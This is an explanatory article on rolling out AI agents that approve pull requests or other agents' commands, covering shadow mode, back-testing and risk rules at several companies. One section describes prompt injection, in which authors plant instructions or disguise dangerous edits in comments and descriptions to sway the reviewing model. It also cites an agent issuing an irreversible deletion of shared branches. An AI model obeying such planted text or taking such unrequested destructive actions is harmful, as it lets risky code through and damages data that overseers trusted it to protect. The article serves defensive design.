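# Introducing AI Review Agents in Stages: Shadow Mode, Comparison with Human Reviewers and Kill Switches

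## What an approving agent does and why it is introduced in stages

An approving agent is an AI system whose approval counts in place of a human reviewer's. So far, these agents are used mainly in software. Many companies require a second person to review and approve a programmer's change before it takes effect, and some now let an AI system do this for some changes. They usually introduce the agent in stages. It first runs alongside human reviewers while its decisions have no effect, then decides on a small class of low-risk changes, and then on a larger class.

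### One change, from proposal to production

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to log customers out after an hour of inactivity instead of half an hour. The developer changes one line on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main copy. Colleagues can see the old line, the new line and the developer's explanation.

Automated tests usually run first. A server builds the program with the new line in it and checks, for example, that a customer can still log in and pay. According to *About protected branches*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, administrators can require these checks to pass before anyone can merge the pull request.

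Then a person reads the change. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. In this case the reviewer might notice, though no test covers it, that staff accounts share the setting, so an unattended laptop in the warehouse would now stay logged in to the order system for an hour. The reviewer requests changes, the developer separates the two settings, and the reviewer approves. Administrators decide how many approvals a pull request needs, and they can require one from the designated owner of the files. They can also make an approval lapse when new edits arrive, which prevents anyone from adding unreviewed code to an approved pull request.

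Merging adds the change to the main copy, and from there it goes to production, the live service that customers use. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at the company usually release a change in steps, watch logs and other signals for trouble, and roll back quickly if they find any. A developer can also revert the change. On GitHub, a revert is a new pull request that undoes the merged one (GitHub, *Reverting a pull request*). It restores only the code, so if somebody used the warehouse laptop to alter orders in the meantime, the revert does not undo those alterations.

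### Commenting, blocking, approving and merging

"AI code review" can mean any of four powers, with very different risks.

Commenting is the weakest action a review agent can take, and a developer can ignore a bad comment. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, only comments unless an administrator configures it otherwise. GitHub classes its default review as a "Comment", which does not count toward the required approvals.

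An agent that can block a pull request does so either by requesting changes or because administrators have made its verdict a required check. This adds a requirement for merging without removing any existing ones. If the agent wrongly blocks a good change, the change waits until a person overrides the agent.

An approving agent removes a hurdle to merging that a human used to control. Copilot gained this power in September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the feature as off by default, and administrators who turn it on can limit it to chosen repositories (each a project's store of code) and file paths. Every Copilot review now also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment alone doesn't count toward the merge requirements. Two reviews with the same wording can therefore affect merging differently, depending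 on whether Copilot's approvals are enabled.

Merging is a separate permission from approving, but an approval can lead to a merge without anyone intending it. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a feature that merges a pull request once all required reviews and checks have passed. If a team turns that feature on and requires one approval, an agent that may only approve can in effect merge as well, because its approval can be the last missing condition. For changes written by bots, Meta's RADAR system adds a delay between approval and merging, during which a human can still reject the change.

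### Agents that approve another agent's commands

The second kind of approving agent approves or rejects individual commands. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write code and also delete files, download packages and contact other machines. Codex does its routine work inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It needs permission to do anything outside those limits, and until recently it had to interrupt the user to get it.

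Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends the request to a separate agent instead. That agent reads a compact record of the session and the exact action proposed, then approves or denies it with a reason. After a denial, the working agent must either find a materially safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox limits stay the same.

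*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer route by itself after 4 of the denials, and the user had to step in for the other 3.

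Anthropic's counterpart is auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

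This second kind is already common. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An approved command also runs immediately, whereas a pull request that an agent approves may still go through a staged release, and a developer can revert it.

### Why companies want this now

Coding agents have made changes much easier to write but have helped reviewers less. Adams and colleagues report that, over one year at Meta, the number of significant lines in each change a human merged rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase in changes per developer to AI agents. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly three times as much code per developer, but this is only a rough guide because they may not cover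 exactly the same changes. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Adams and colleagues do not publish by how much, but they mention large groups with thousands of reviews pending.

These researchers work at Meta and are arguing for a system they built there, so it helps that outside researchers found much the same pattern elsewhere. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Much of the AI review was commenting,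 so the 84% is not an approval rate. The company was unusually AI-friendly, and He and colleagues treat their productivity estimates as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

Some companies already let agents approve pull requests as well as comment on them. At Intercom, which makes customer service software, agents drive over 93% of pull requests in the two main codebases, and over 19% get automatic approval with no human reviewer, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*.

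With commands, the pressure comes from interruptions. A user who has to answer a permission prompt every few minutes cannot leave an agent to work overnight, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts anyway.

None of this shows that an agent's approvals are any good. A company with too much to review could also train more reviewers or ask for fewer changes. But the backlog does show that human review of every change is already slipping, sometimes without anyone having decided to relax it. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review.

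### Two errors with unequal costs

An approving agent can make two kinds of mistakes. A false approval is an approval of something the agent should have stopped or sent to a human. In a needless escalation, the agent blocks something safe, or passes it to a human, when it could have approved it. (Escalation on its own means passing a case to a human instead of approving it.) A false approval need not break anything. If company policy reserves login code for human reviewers and the agent approves the shop's one-line change, that is a false approval even if the line is correct.

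Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web hosting company's account of its own rollout, describes two mistakes an approving agent can make. Wrongly marking a change as high-risk leads to one unnecessary review, but wrongly marking it as low-risk lets risky code ship unreviewed. Vercel therefore tuned its agent to err toward marking changes as high-risk.

A little arithmetic shows how strong that preference should be. Let *r* be the cost of one human review, *C* the damage if a bad change gets through, *p* the chance that a given change is bad, and *h* the chance that the human reviewer would catch it. Sending the change to a person costs *r* and prevents an expected loss of *p* × *h* × *C*. Approving without a human is the cheaper choice only when

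*p* < *r* / (*h* × *C*).

As an invented example, suppose a human review takes 20 minutes, a bad change takes 40 hours to repair, and the reviewer catches every bad change. The agent should then approve a change only when the chance of a problem is below 1 in 120. If the reviewer would catch only half of the bad changes, the limit rises to 1 in 60, so how much the agent should do depends partly on how good the human reviewers are. For a change that could cause 4,000 hours of damage, again with a perfect reviewer, the limit is 1 in 12,000. A few weeks of records could not confirm an error rate that low, which is a good reason for a rule that keeps such changes away from the agent, regardless of the confidence it reports.

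False approvals are also harder to find than needless escalations. A needless escalation goes to a person, who can see that the change was harmless, but a false approval may stay hidden until something fails, or even longer if nobody traces the failure back to it.

The difference in harm between a wrong approval and a wrong block can be even greater for commands. According to Anthropic, an agent needs only a single retry after auto mode blocks a safe command, since it usually finds another way. But a dangerous command that auto mode allows may delete a database that a revert can't restore.

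Needless escalations also do harm, though. An agent that escalates everything does nothing to reduce the backlog. Constant interruptions also push people to remove the check altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had told Codex to run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which covers almost anything a program can do.

### The usual stages

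A full rollout has five stages. First, the company back-tests the agent on past pull requests whose human decisions and outcomes are already known. Second, in shadow mode, the agent reviews live pull requests and the company records its decisions, but they have no effect. Third, developers see the agent's verdict as advice and can dispute it, while a human still decides. Fourth, the agent's approval starts to count, but only for a narrow class of low-risk changes. Fifth, the company widens that class if the results meet conditions it set beforehand.

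Companies skip or merge some of these stages. Vercel went from silent labels to visible labels to real approvals. At the software company Ona, the agent was already commenting on every pull request when the team started to consider approvals. Stark says the team spent two weeks tracking the pull requests where the human reviewer had added nothing beyond approval. These were mostly small changes that passed their tests and touched nothing sensitive, and the team based its approval policy on that pattern.

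Giving the agent full authority immediately would save some weeks, but the company would lack the evidence it needs to judge the agent. When the agent approves a pull request and no human reads it, nobody learns what a human reviewer would have decided. In shadow mode, the company has both decisions on the same change and can investigate every disagreement.

After an immediate switch, a team can only compare results from before and after, which is weak evidence. Suppose developers reverted 2% of changes in the month before the switch and 2% in the month after. The agent may be as careful as the people it replaced, or the later changes may have been easier, or fewer people may have noticed faults because fewer were reading the code. Even Meta's gradual rollout has some of this problem. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that the mix of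 eligible changes may have shifted over time. Vercel had a comparison group, because some low-risk pull requests still got a human review after the agent began approving. But engineers could choose which changes to send to a colleague, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

A company could give the agent full authority and restore a fair comparison by having people re-check a random tenth of its approvals. But the reviewers would find false approvals only after the changes had merged, including changes to payments and logins, where a revert is least likely to undo the harm.

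## Which decisions the agent is allowed to make

Changes to payments and logins are obvious ones to keep away from an approving agent. Other changes are harder to sort, and companies have drawn the line in quite different places. Meta has published its rules for RADAR in unusual detail. Adams and colleagues describe the system as a funnel in which most pull requests must pass every stage, and any that fail a stage go to a human reviewer.

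### RADAR, stage by stage

RADAR first sorts pull requests by who or what wrote them. It gives the lightest review to those from programs that rewrite code by fixed rules, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to its successor. Engineers vet the rules once, and RADAR then approves the resulting pull requests without a language model reading each one. When a language model writes the edits, they can differ each time, so RADAR assesses every pull request separately.

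Many of Meta's AI-written changes come from RACER, a tool that hands routine maintenance to an AI agent. RACER works from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts for jobs such as removing dead code. RADAR assesses each runbook on its own record, so two runbooks that make identical edits could be treated differently. Over the last 60 days, a runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents and few reverts, human reviewers must have rejected few of them, and enough must have merged to make these figures reliable. Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 pull requests, and Meta permanently bars some runbooks that caused incidents or that target sensitive code.

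When a person wrote the change, RADAR checks the author instead. The author must be a software engineer, a data scientist or someone who has committed more than ten changes in the past year. Software engineering interns need at least 60 days at the company. The author must also have an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns responding to failures.

RADAR then applies fixed rules that involve no judgement. It doesn't approve changes to open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or code that requires extra reviews. For human-written changes, it also rules out drafts, changes a reviewer has already rejected, and changes that touch certain files or contain certain phrases.

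The next stage is a learned risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that Meta used during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when the company holds back risky changes. The model used about a dozen facts about each change, including how many lines and files it touched, how many changes its author had made before, and whether a file it touched had caused an earlier incident. It weighted these facts according to which past changes had caused incidents.

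RADAR turns the score into a percentile. A cut-off of P5 lets through only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores, P20 the lowest 20%, and P50 the lower half. The cut-off is P5 by default for human-written changes, generally P20 for bots, and P50 for runbooks with a strong safety record. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own cut-offs, and Adams and colleagues mention one that effectively bypasses the score for bots and relies on the language-model reviewer.

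Adams and colleagues don't explain the exact cut-off figures, but people probably face the strictest one because a person's next change may be nothing like the last. A runbook does the same job hundreds of times, so Meta can see how that job usually turns out.

A percentile only ranks changes against each other, so if all of Meta's code became riskier, P50 would still let half of it through. Some changes in the safer half also cause incidents. Abreu and colleagues tested their early model on 181,052 changes, 305 of which had caused incidents, and 84.6% of those fell in the half it rated riskier. That leaves about 47 in the safer half, or roughly 1 change in 1,900, compared with 1 in 350 in the riskier half. Meta has developed the score a good deal since then, but some dangerous changes will always get low scores, and the early model couldn't detect them because it didn't take the code itself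 as input.

RADAR's language-model reviewer checks whether each edit in a pull request falls into a safe category, such as formatting, documentation, added tests or the removal of dead code. It also looks for risk signals, such as logic errors, security holes or large structural changes. For an automatic approval, every edit must be in a safe category and the reviewer must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal disqualifies the pull request, whatever the confidence. This rule probably provides more protection than the confidence threshold, because a language model's 8 out of 10 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right unless somebody has compared such scores with outcomes.

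Before a change merges, RADAR runs final validation checks that don't use a language model. Bot-written changes are also subject to the daily caps and the delay before merging. A human-written change that passes the stages so far can merge at once, and a colleague reads it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and if the change meets those too, nobody has to read it. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

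### Four smaller designs

Few companies have an archive of incidents like Meta's to train a risk score on. Smaller companies instead use written rules and a language model's assessment of the change, in varying proportions.

Ona's design is close to a checklist. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, lists six conditions. The pull request must add and delete fewer than 1,000 lines in total. It must also leave five things alone:

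- database migrations, which are scripts that alter a database's structure
- protobuf files, which define the messages that programs exchange
- infrastructure and the setup for automated builds and tests
- login and permission logic
- audit logs and monitoring

A pull request that fails any of the six conditions goes to a person. The agent also reviews the code, and can escalate a pull request that meets all six if it finds a problem. Engineers can't declare their own changes low-risk, because Stark thinks that would tempt them to game the system. A person always merges the pull request.

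A checklist is easy to audit, but it only covers the risks someone thought to list. PagerDuty, which makes incident-response software, points out that a one-line billing change can carry more risk than a much larger documentation update. Billing isn't on Ona's list, so such a change could meet all six conditions, and then only the agent's own review could stop it.

Vercel lets the model decide more. A language model reads the code changes, title and description, and labels the pull request HIGH or LOW. Authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as HIGH, while styling, tests, documentation and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) count as LOW. The model has to quote lines from the change before it gives the label, so that its decision is based on the code rather than a reassuring title. Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request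 that changes 100 or more files is always HIGH, and files with designated owners always need a human reviewer.

The model labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes HIGH, compared with 0.2% of styling changes. So about one in twelve security changes was labelled LOW. Some of those may have been harmless, and the rule on protected files would have stopped others. The model defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the code, even though Vercel prefers to err towards HIGH. This could let through a change whose danger lies outside the edited lines. A change labelled LOW can also be wrong, such as a styling change that makes a button unreadable.

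Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data, splits the review among more than a dozen specialized language-model reviewers (North, 2026, *Review is the bottleneck now*). Each covers one concern, such as database migrations, the quality of the tests, or keeping one customer's data away from another. They all start from the question of what users would see break if the change were wrong, and they report findings, each with a severity and a confidence score. An ordinary program then turns the findings into a grade of LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH and decides whether the agent may approve the change.

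For each repository, Rewind also keeps a list of files that always need human review, whatever the specialists find, including files that deal with authentication, secrets and encryption. An AI model drafted the lists by scanning the repositories. Staff then reviewed each list, removing entries that didn't fit and adding risky files the model had missed.

Customer.io, which makes marketing software, has an AI system that assesses pull requests in a fixed order. According to Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, the system first measures complexity by counting the lines, files and components a change affects. It then raises the rating if the change touches a risky area such as permissions. It considers evidence of quality, such as tests or a plan for undoing the change, only after those two steps. Tests can raise confidence in a complicated change but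 can't make it count as simple. Architectural and infrastructure changes need a human however good the tests are.

Without that separation, an author could get a sprawling change approved by adding enough tests, and coding agents can write hundreds of them. Bates also describes a bug that tests didn't catch. A developer needed to send a user's ID and activity to an external service and reused an existing data object that had both. The code was tidy, but the object also contained the user's name and email address, and the service stored everything it received. Customer.io's agent traced where the data went and escalated the change.

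### A small migration and a large regenerated client

North compares two pull requests for which these rules can produce very different results. One is a twelve-line migration that adds an index, which speeds up searches, to a table with 50 million rows. The other is a 3,000-line change that regenerates an API client, the code one program uses to call another, after the interface between them changed.

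The migration is the dangerous change. OGP's *Bumper* (2026), a project page from a Singapore government software team, explains that a database may lock data during a migration. Nobody would notice the lock on a small table, but on a table with 50 million rows it can last long enough to take the service down.

At Ona, both pull requests go to a human, because one contains a migration, which the rules bar the agent from approving, and the other, the client, exceeds the 1,000-line limit. At Rewind, the migration specialist should flag that the index could lock a busy table, which makes the change HIGH and sends it to a person. The client is well under Rewind's limit of about 10,000 lines, so the agent can approve it if it touches no protected files and the specialists find nothing wrong.

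Both designs stop the migration, but Ona's rule would do so even if the model failed to detect the locking problem. Rewind relies on the specialist to detect it, unless the repository's protected list includes migrations. The drawback of Ona's rule is that it also escalates harmless migrations, such as one that adds an index to an empty table.

Ona's escalation of the client seems needless, but only if all 3,000 lines really are the generator's output. Someone could have edited a line by hand, and a human or AI reviewer might miss it. A better check would be to run the generator again and compare the results. If they match, the number of lines hardly matters. Meta treats fixed recipes similarly, in that its engineers vet the program that makes the edits instead of each edit.

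### Is size a sign of risk?

North uses this pair to argue that a pull request's risk "has almost nothing to do with its line count". The argument comes from the incident-management company Rootly, but in Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule*, the safe 3,000-line change is a new feature behind a feature flag, a switch that keeps new code off until somebody turns it on. That change is safe because of how Rootly releases it, and the code could still be full of bugs.

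Intercom's agent, by contrast, won't approve large pull requests and requires authors to break them up, because small changes are easier to test, understand and roll back. The company hasn't published a firm size limit. In Fin's *Webinar Q&A*, from the same company, a participant mentions a limit of 150 lines, and the answer neither confirms nor corrects it. Another answer describes size as one of several inputs.

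The best evidence on line counts comes from *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model trained on 2,980 changes at Amazon's Prime Video, 149 of which had caused incidents. Given only measures of a change's size, such as the number of lines and files changed, the model caught 61% of the risky changes, and 54% of the changes it flagged were risky. Only 5% of all the changes were risky, so the model's flags were right more than ten times as often as random flags would have been. Size therefore seems to be a useful predictor of risk.

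But size added nothing once the model had other information. Kurup and colleagues gave it measures of the code's structure, such as how deeply conditions are nested, along with style violations and the type of change. Removing the size measures then barely changed its combined accuracy score, from 0.846 to 0.848. Size seems to work mostly as a stand-in for complexity. The exact figures may not carry over to other companies, because the study had only 149 risky changes, taken from the parts of the code with the most incident-linked changes.

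Size also matters because reviewers get tired. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 open-source pull requests that each changed more than one file. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would get any review comment by about 8.7%. Later bug fixes were least common for pull requests with around ten files and slightly more common for smaller and larger ones. The sample had no single-file pull requests, so it doesn't show whether a change like the twelve-line migration is safer than average.

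Rewind's own limit is 10,000 lines because North doubts that any reviewer, human or machine, can usefully hold more than that in mind. However, GitHub removed Copilot's review limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines in August 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Copilot now accepts larger changes, but the removal doesn't show that it reviews them equally well.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. North objects to approving changes just because they are small, and neither Ona nor Intercom does that. At both companies, a small change must still pass every other check. A size limit used this way can't cause the migration to be wrongly approved. Its main drawback is that it needlessly escalates changes like the client one.

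It also affects how people write code. Stark reports that Ona's engineers now favour smaller, more focused pull requests, which he counts as a benefit. Rootly had a worse experience when it asked coding agents to split whole features into a series of small pull requests. Comments on the second pull request would depend on decisions in the fourth, and reviewers had to piece the feature together across five browser tabs. An agent that reviews each pull request separately could approve all five without assessing the whole feature.

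On balance, it makes sense to cap the size of a change at what the reviewer can handle, and not to count small size in a change's favor. Meta uses past incidents to determine how much size counts, which is probably better still for companies with enough incidents to learn from.

### Keeping the model's judgement apart from the rule

At Meta, Vercel and Rewind, the language model produces a label, a score or a list of findings, and ordinary software applies a fixed rule to that output to decide whether to approve the change. This separation may seem minor, since a model that can label a change LOW could just as easily approve it.

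Engineers can test the rule because the same findings always lead to the same decision. For example, they can check that a serious migration finding blocks approval. They can also explain a decision afterwards. North says an auditor who asks why a pull request was approved can find the answer in a settings file and a few hundred lines of code. A company that wants to be stricter can raise the required confidence from 8 to 9 without rewriting the model's instructions, which could change other behaviour.

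Fixed rules also still apply when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. PostHog, a product analytics company, runs its fixed safety checks before a language model looks for serious problems (*10,000 PRs a month is easy*).

Kurup and colleagues have some evidence that this division can also improve accuracy. They used a language model to measure features of each change and trained a simpler model to make the decision. It caught 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its warnings were right. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide directly, it caught about as many but raised more than five false alarms for every correct warning. The size of this gap is weak evidence about today's agents, because Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, well behind the current ones, and the simpler model was trained on Prime Video's own incidents.

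The separation is less sharp in some products. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, sells approval agents for pull requests. A copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes describes a maximum risk level that the agent may approve, and findings from Cursor's other reviewers can block approval. But teams write much of their policy as plain text, which the agent reads and applies. If policies conflict and it isn't clear which is more specific, the agent should follow the stricter one. Plain-text policies are more flexible than a settings file, but they're harder to test because a model interprets the rule as well as the code.

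None of this corrects a bad judgement. If Rewind's migration specialist misses the lock and no other rule applies, the program will grade the change LOW and let the agent approve it.

### When the change itself misleads the model

The author of a pull request controls much of what the model reads and can try to sway its review through a code comment or description, perhaps by giving it instructions or presenting a dangerous edit as routine. This is a form of prompt injection, and no known defence stops it reliably. Vercel cites research in which attackers got past twelve published defences, with success rates of 71% or more.

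Vercel therefore tries to limit what a successful attack could achieve. Its classifier has no tools, so it can't run code, open files or contact other systems. It can return only two labels, which lead to an approval or a warning comment. If its answer is invalid, the pull request goes to a person. Pull requests from first-time contributors and other untrusted authors get a label but never an automatic approval. Vercel also removes invisible characters that could hide instructions and tests the classifier against three kinds of attack before every release.

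An attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled LOW, so the worst case is more serious than the one Vercel describes, in which one low-risk pull request gets automatic approval. The two fixed rules would still apply, but a dangerous change from a trusted author could get through if it changed fewer than 100 files and avoided the protected ones.

Restricting authors helps most against strangers. It helps less if someone has stolen a trusted account, or if a trusted developer's coding agent has copied text from a web page or bug report. For the second problem, GitHub's tools for running agents include a filter that can limit what an agent reads based on how much the project trusts whoever wrote it. A trusted reviewer can also label an item as safe to read.

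Taking away the model's tools can make it miss problems. Intercom's agent once flagged a one-line change to some text on the site. The flag looked like a mistake until engineers found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A model that sees only the edited lines would have missed the contradiction. Intercom runs its agent in isolated, short-lived containers, where it can read the code but not change it. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* similarly recommends giving such systems read-only permissions by default, cleaning untrusted text before the model sees it, and having a person approve anything that touches production. Read access still carries some risk, because an agent that reads more of the code also reads more text that somebody could have planted there.

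## Running the agent in shadow mode

Once a company has decided which pull requests an agent may approve, it can test those rules and the agent together in shadow mode, before either has any effect. Web companies, banks and hospitals used versions of this method before AI agents could review code.

### Where the method comes from

In February 2008, Facebook began a "dark launch" of its chat feature. Facebook explained at the time that its ordinary pages connected to the new chat servers, requested information about who was online and simulated sending messages, but users saw nothing new. According to the engineers' slides, hosted by the software company ProcessOne (2025), the full release, to 70 million users, came on April 23 of that year. The engineers were testing whether the servers could take the load, so they had no decisions to check.

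Banks can make a similar comparison when they adjust a model, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default. They run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. The OCC (2011), a US bank regulator, called this "parallel outcomes analysis". It advised that an adjusted model that did no better than the original probably needed more work before replacing the original. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which superseded the OCC's guidance, still recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes. But it excludes generative and agentic AI, so it has no specific test for an approving agent at a bank.

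Hospitals call their version of shadow mode a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have an obstruction that will need surgery. The model had scored 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on new patients while doctors treated them without seeing its predictions. Its score fell to 0.50, and at the chosen cut-off it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

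The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images brought the score back to about 0.85, and a retrained model scored above 0.9 in a second silent trial. The earlier test had missed the problem because its images came from the same collection as the training images. An approving agent could fail similarly if, for example, it had been tested on old pull requests with finished descriptions and then had to review live ones before their authors had written descriptions.

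There is no standard way to run these trials, even in medicine. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance and wide variation in terms and reporting. Software companies also use the terms loosely, so it helps to check who could see the agent's verdict during any "shadow" period.

### How to record a decision that has no effect

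A pull request often changes during review, so the company first has to record exactly which version the agent reads. Git, which most teams use to track code, gives every saved version its own identifier. If the agent reviews one version and a colleague approves a later one, the company shouldn't compare the two verdicts, because they are about different code. It can avoid this mismatch by having the agent review every new version. It should also save the title and description as they were at the time of the review, because the agent reads those too.

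Next, the company gives the agent credentials that let it read code but not submit reviews. Telling the agent in its prompt not to approve anything is much weaker, because the model can misread the instruction or planted text can override it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that help run computer services, recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context so that the platform around the agent enforces the limit.

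The company then hides the verdict from the reviewer, and preferably from the author, who might otherwise mention it to the reviewer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how a children's hospital did this for six months. Researchers stored a model's predictions for 1,052 admissions, hid them from clinicians, and then compared them with what happened to the patients.

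The company should save each verdict as the agent gives it. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving AI workflows more autonomy in steps, warns against reconstructing predictions from logs afterwards. By then someone may have changed the prompt or the model, and nobody can be sure which version produced which answer.

Finally, the company adds the human reviewer's decision, which usually arrives within hours or days, and the later outcome, which can take weeks. GitHub also recommends recording who or what made any later correction, and whether that source is trustworthy. For example, if a release tool reverts a batch of 30 changes because one of them failed, the other 29 reverts aren't evidence of bad code.

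For the online shop's change to its logout time, the finished record might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pull request | 4127, "Log customers out after one hour" |
| Version reviewed | 9f3c2e1, compared with main copy 51ab07d |
| Model, prompt and rules | model release of 2 November; prompt 14; rules 6 |
| Fixed rules | passed: 1 file, 2 lines, no protected files |
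| Agent's verdict | approve |
| Agent's reasons | only the time limit changes; the login tests pass |
| Evidence quoted | the old and new versions of the line |
| Delay and cost | 89 seconds; $0.31 |
| Human decision | changes requested after 83 minutes, on version 9f3c2e1 |
| Human's reason | staff accounts share this setting |
| Outcome after 30 days | merged as version c07d4b8; no revert or incident |

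The agent never checked who else used the setting, so it would have approved a change that a human stopped. Without the field for the agent's reasons, the company would know about the mistake but not whether to change the prompt, give the agent access to more of the code or protect the file.

Nothing went wrong after the merge, but that doesn't show the agent was right, because the shop merged the corrected version, not the one the agent would have approved. The record therefore needs both version numbers.

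The cost field matters because costs vary widely between designs. Vercel pays about 5 cents for each assessment by its single classifier. North reports that Rewind, which uses many specialists, costs an average of about 73 cents per pull request, with some large changes costing over $12.

This procedure works less well for agents that approve another agent's commands. A company can run the approving agent silently while users keep answering the permission prompts, and log both answers. But if the approving agent would have denied a command that the user allows, the command still runs, and everything the working agent does next depends on it. The log therefore can't show whether a denial would have led to a safer route or to an interruption.

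### What back-tests, hidden runs and visible advice can show

Because a back-test uses past pull requests, it can cover months of work in a day or so. The OCC's definition requires the test period to be one that the developers didn't use to build the model. So a team that adjusted its prompt on pull requests from January should back-test it on those from February.

Rewind did its back-test before building the system. According to North, the company used Claude Code to run a simulated version of its reviewers on about 3,000 past pull requests and estimate how many the agent would approve, where it would have disagreed with the people who shipped the changes, and what each review would cost. Rewind used the results to decide whether the project was worth doing and to set its budget and its target, which was for AI alone to review 30–40% of pull requests. The cost estimate was fairly accurate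 in live use. The approval rate was around 40%, the top of the range, which North attributes partly to a large number of one-line updates to shared libraries.

Cost and volume are easiest to learn from a back-test. Safety is harder, because nobody knows what would have happened if the company had merged the changes its reviewers stopped. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turned down. Lending to all of them to find out who would repay would cost too much, so lenders estimate it. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), from the FDIC, another US bank regulator, describes this procedure, called reject inference. A software company can do somewhat better by running a rejected change on a test system, but this only reveals faults that show up there.

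A back-test can also give the agent information that did not exist when the change was submitted for review. The agent must not see the reviewer's comments or later changes, such as one titled "fix crash caused by new timeout". If the code is public, the model's training data may also include the change and its aftermath.

Meta instead uses past outcomes to assess the tool that writes the code. The 60-day record that Adams and colleagues describe covers the changes a runbook produced, so it doesn't show whether the approving agent would have spotted the bad changes.

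A hidden shadow run avoids the hindsight problem, because nobody knows the outcome yet. It also tests the agent with the data and connections it will have in use. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on introducing agents at smaller companies, lists what such a period can reveal, including missing data, fragile links between systems, employees' unrecorded corrections and needless escalations.

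The human decision in a hidden run is independent of the agent's, but it is still just another opinion. The FDIC manual calls this kind of comparison benchmarking and distinguishes it from back-testing, which uses actual outcomes. Benchmarking gives results sooner, but a difference doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. A close match doesn't prove it right either, and the OCC warned banks not to take too much comfort from one. A company therefore has to investigate the disagreements and keep adding outcomes to the log after the trial ends.

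Showing developers the agent's verdicts can reveal whether they understand its reasons and which verdicts they dispute. But once reviewers can see a verdict, their decisions are no longer independent of it. They may read a change less carefully because the agent has approved it. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid its system's output from radiologists partly to rule out this bias. Some reviewers may instead distrust the agent and read more carefully than usual, which would also distort the comparison.

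A company that wants developers' reactions as well as reviewers' independent decisions could show the agent's verdict on most pull requests and hide it on a random fifth. If reviewers agree with the agent more often when they can see its verdict, the difference measures how much the verdict influences them.

### The trial periods at Rewind, Vercel and Ona

Rewind spent one week in what North calls shadow mode. The agent reviewed every pull request across more than 400 repositories and posted its verdicts, which didn't affect merging. Rewind looked at where the agent disagreed with humans and fixed the problems it found. This was visible advice under the distinction above, because reviewers could read the agent's verdict before giving their own. Their agreement with it is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been in a hidden run.

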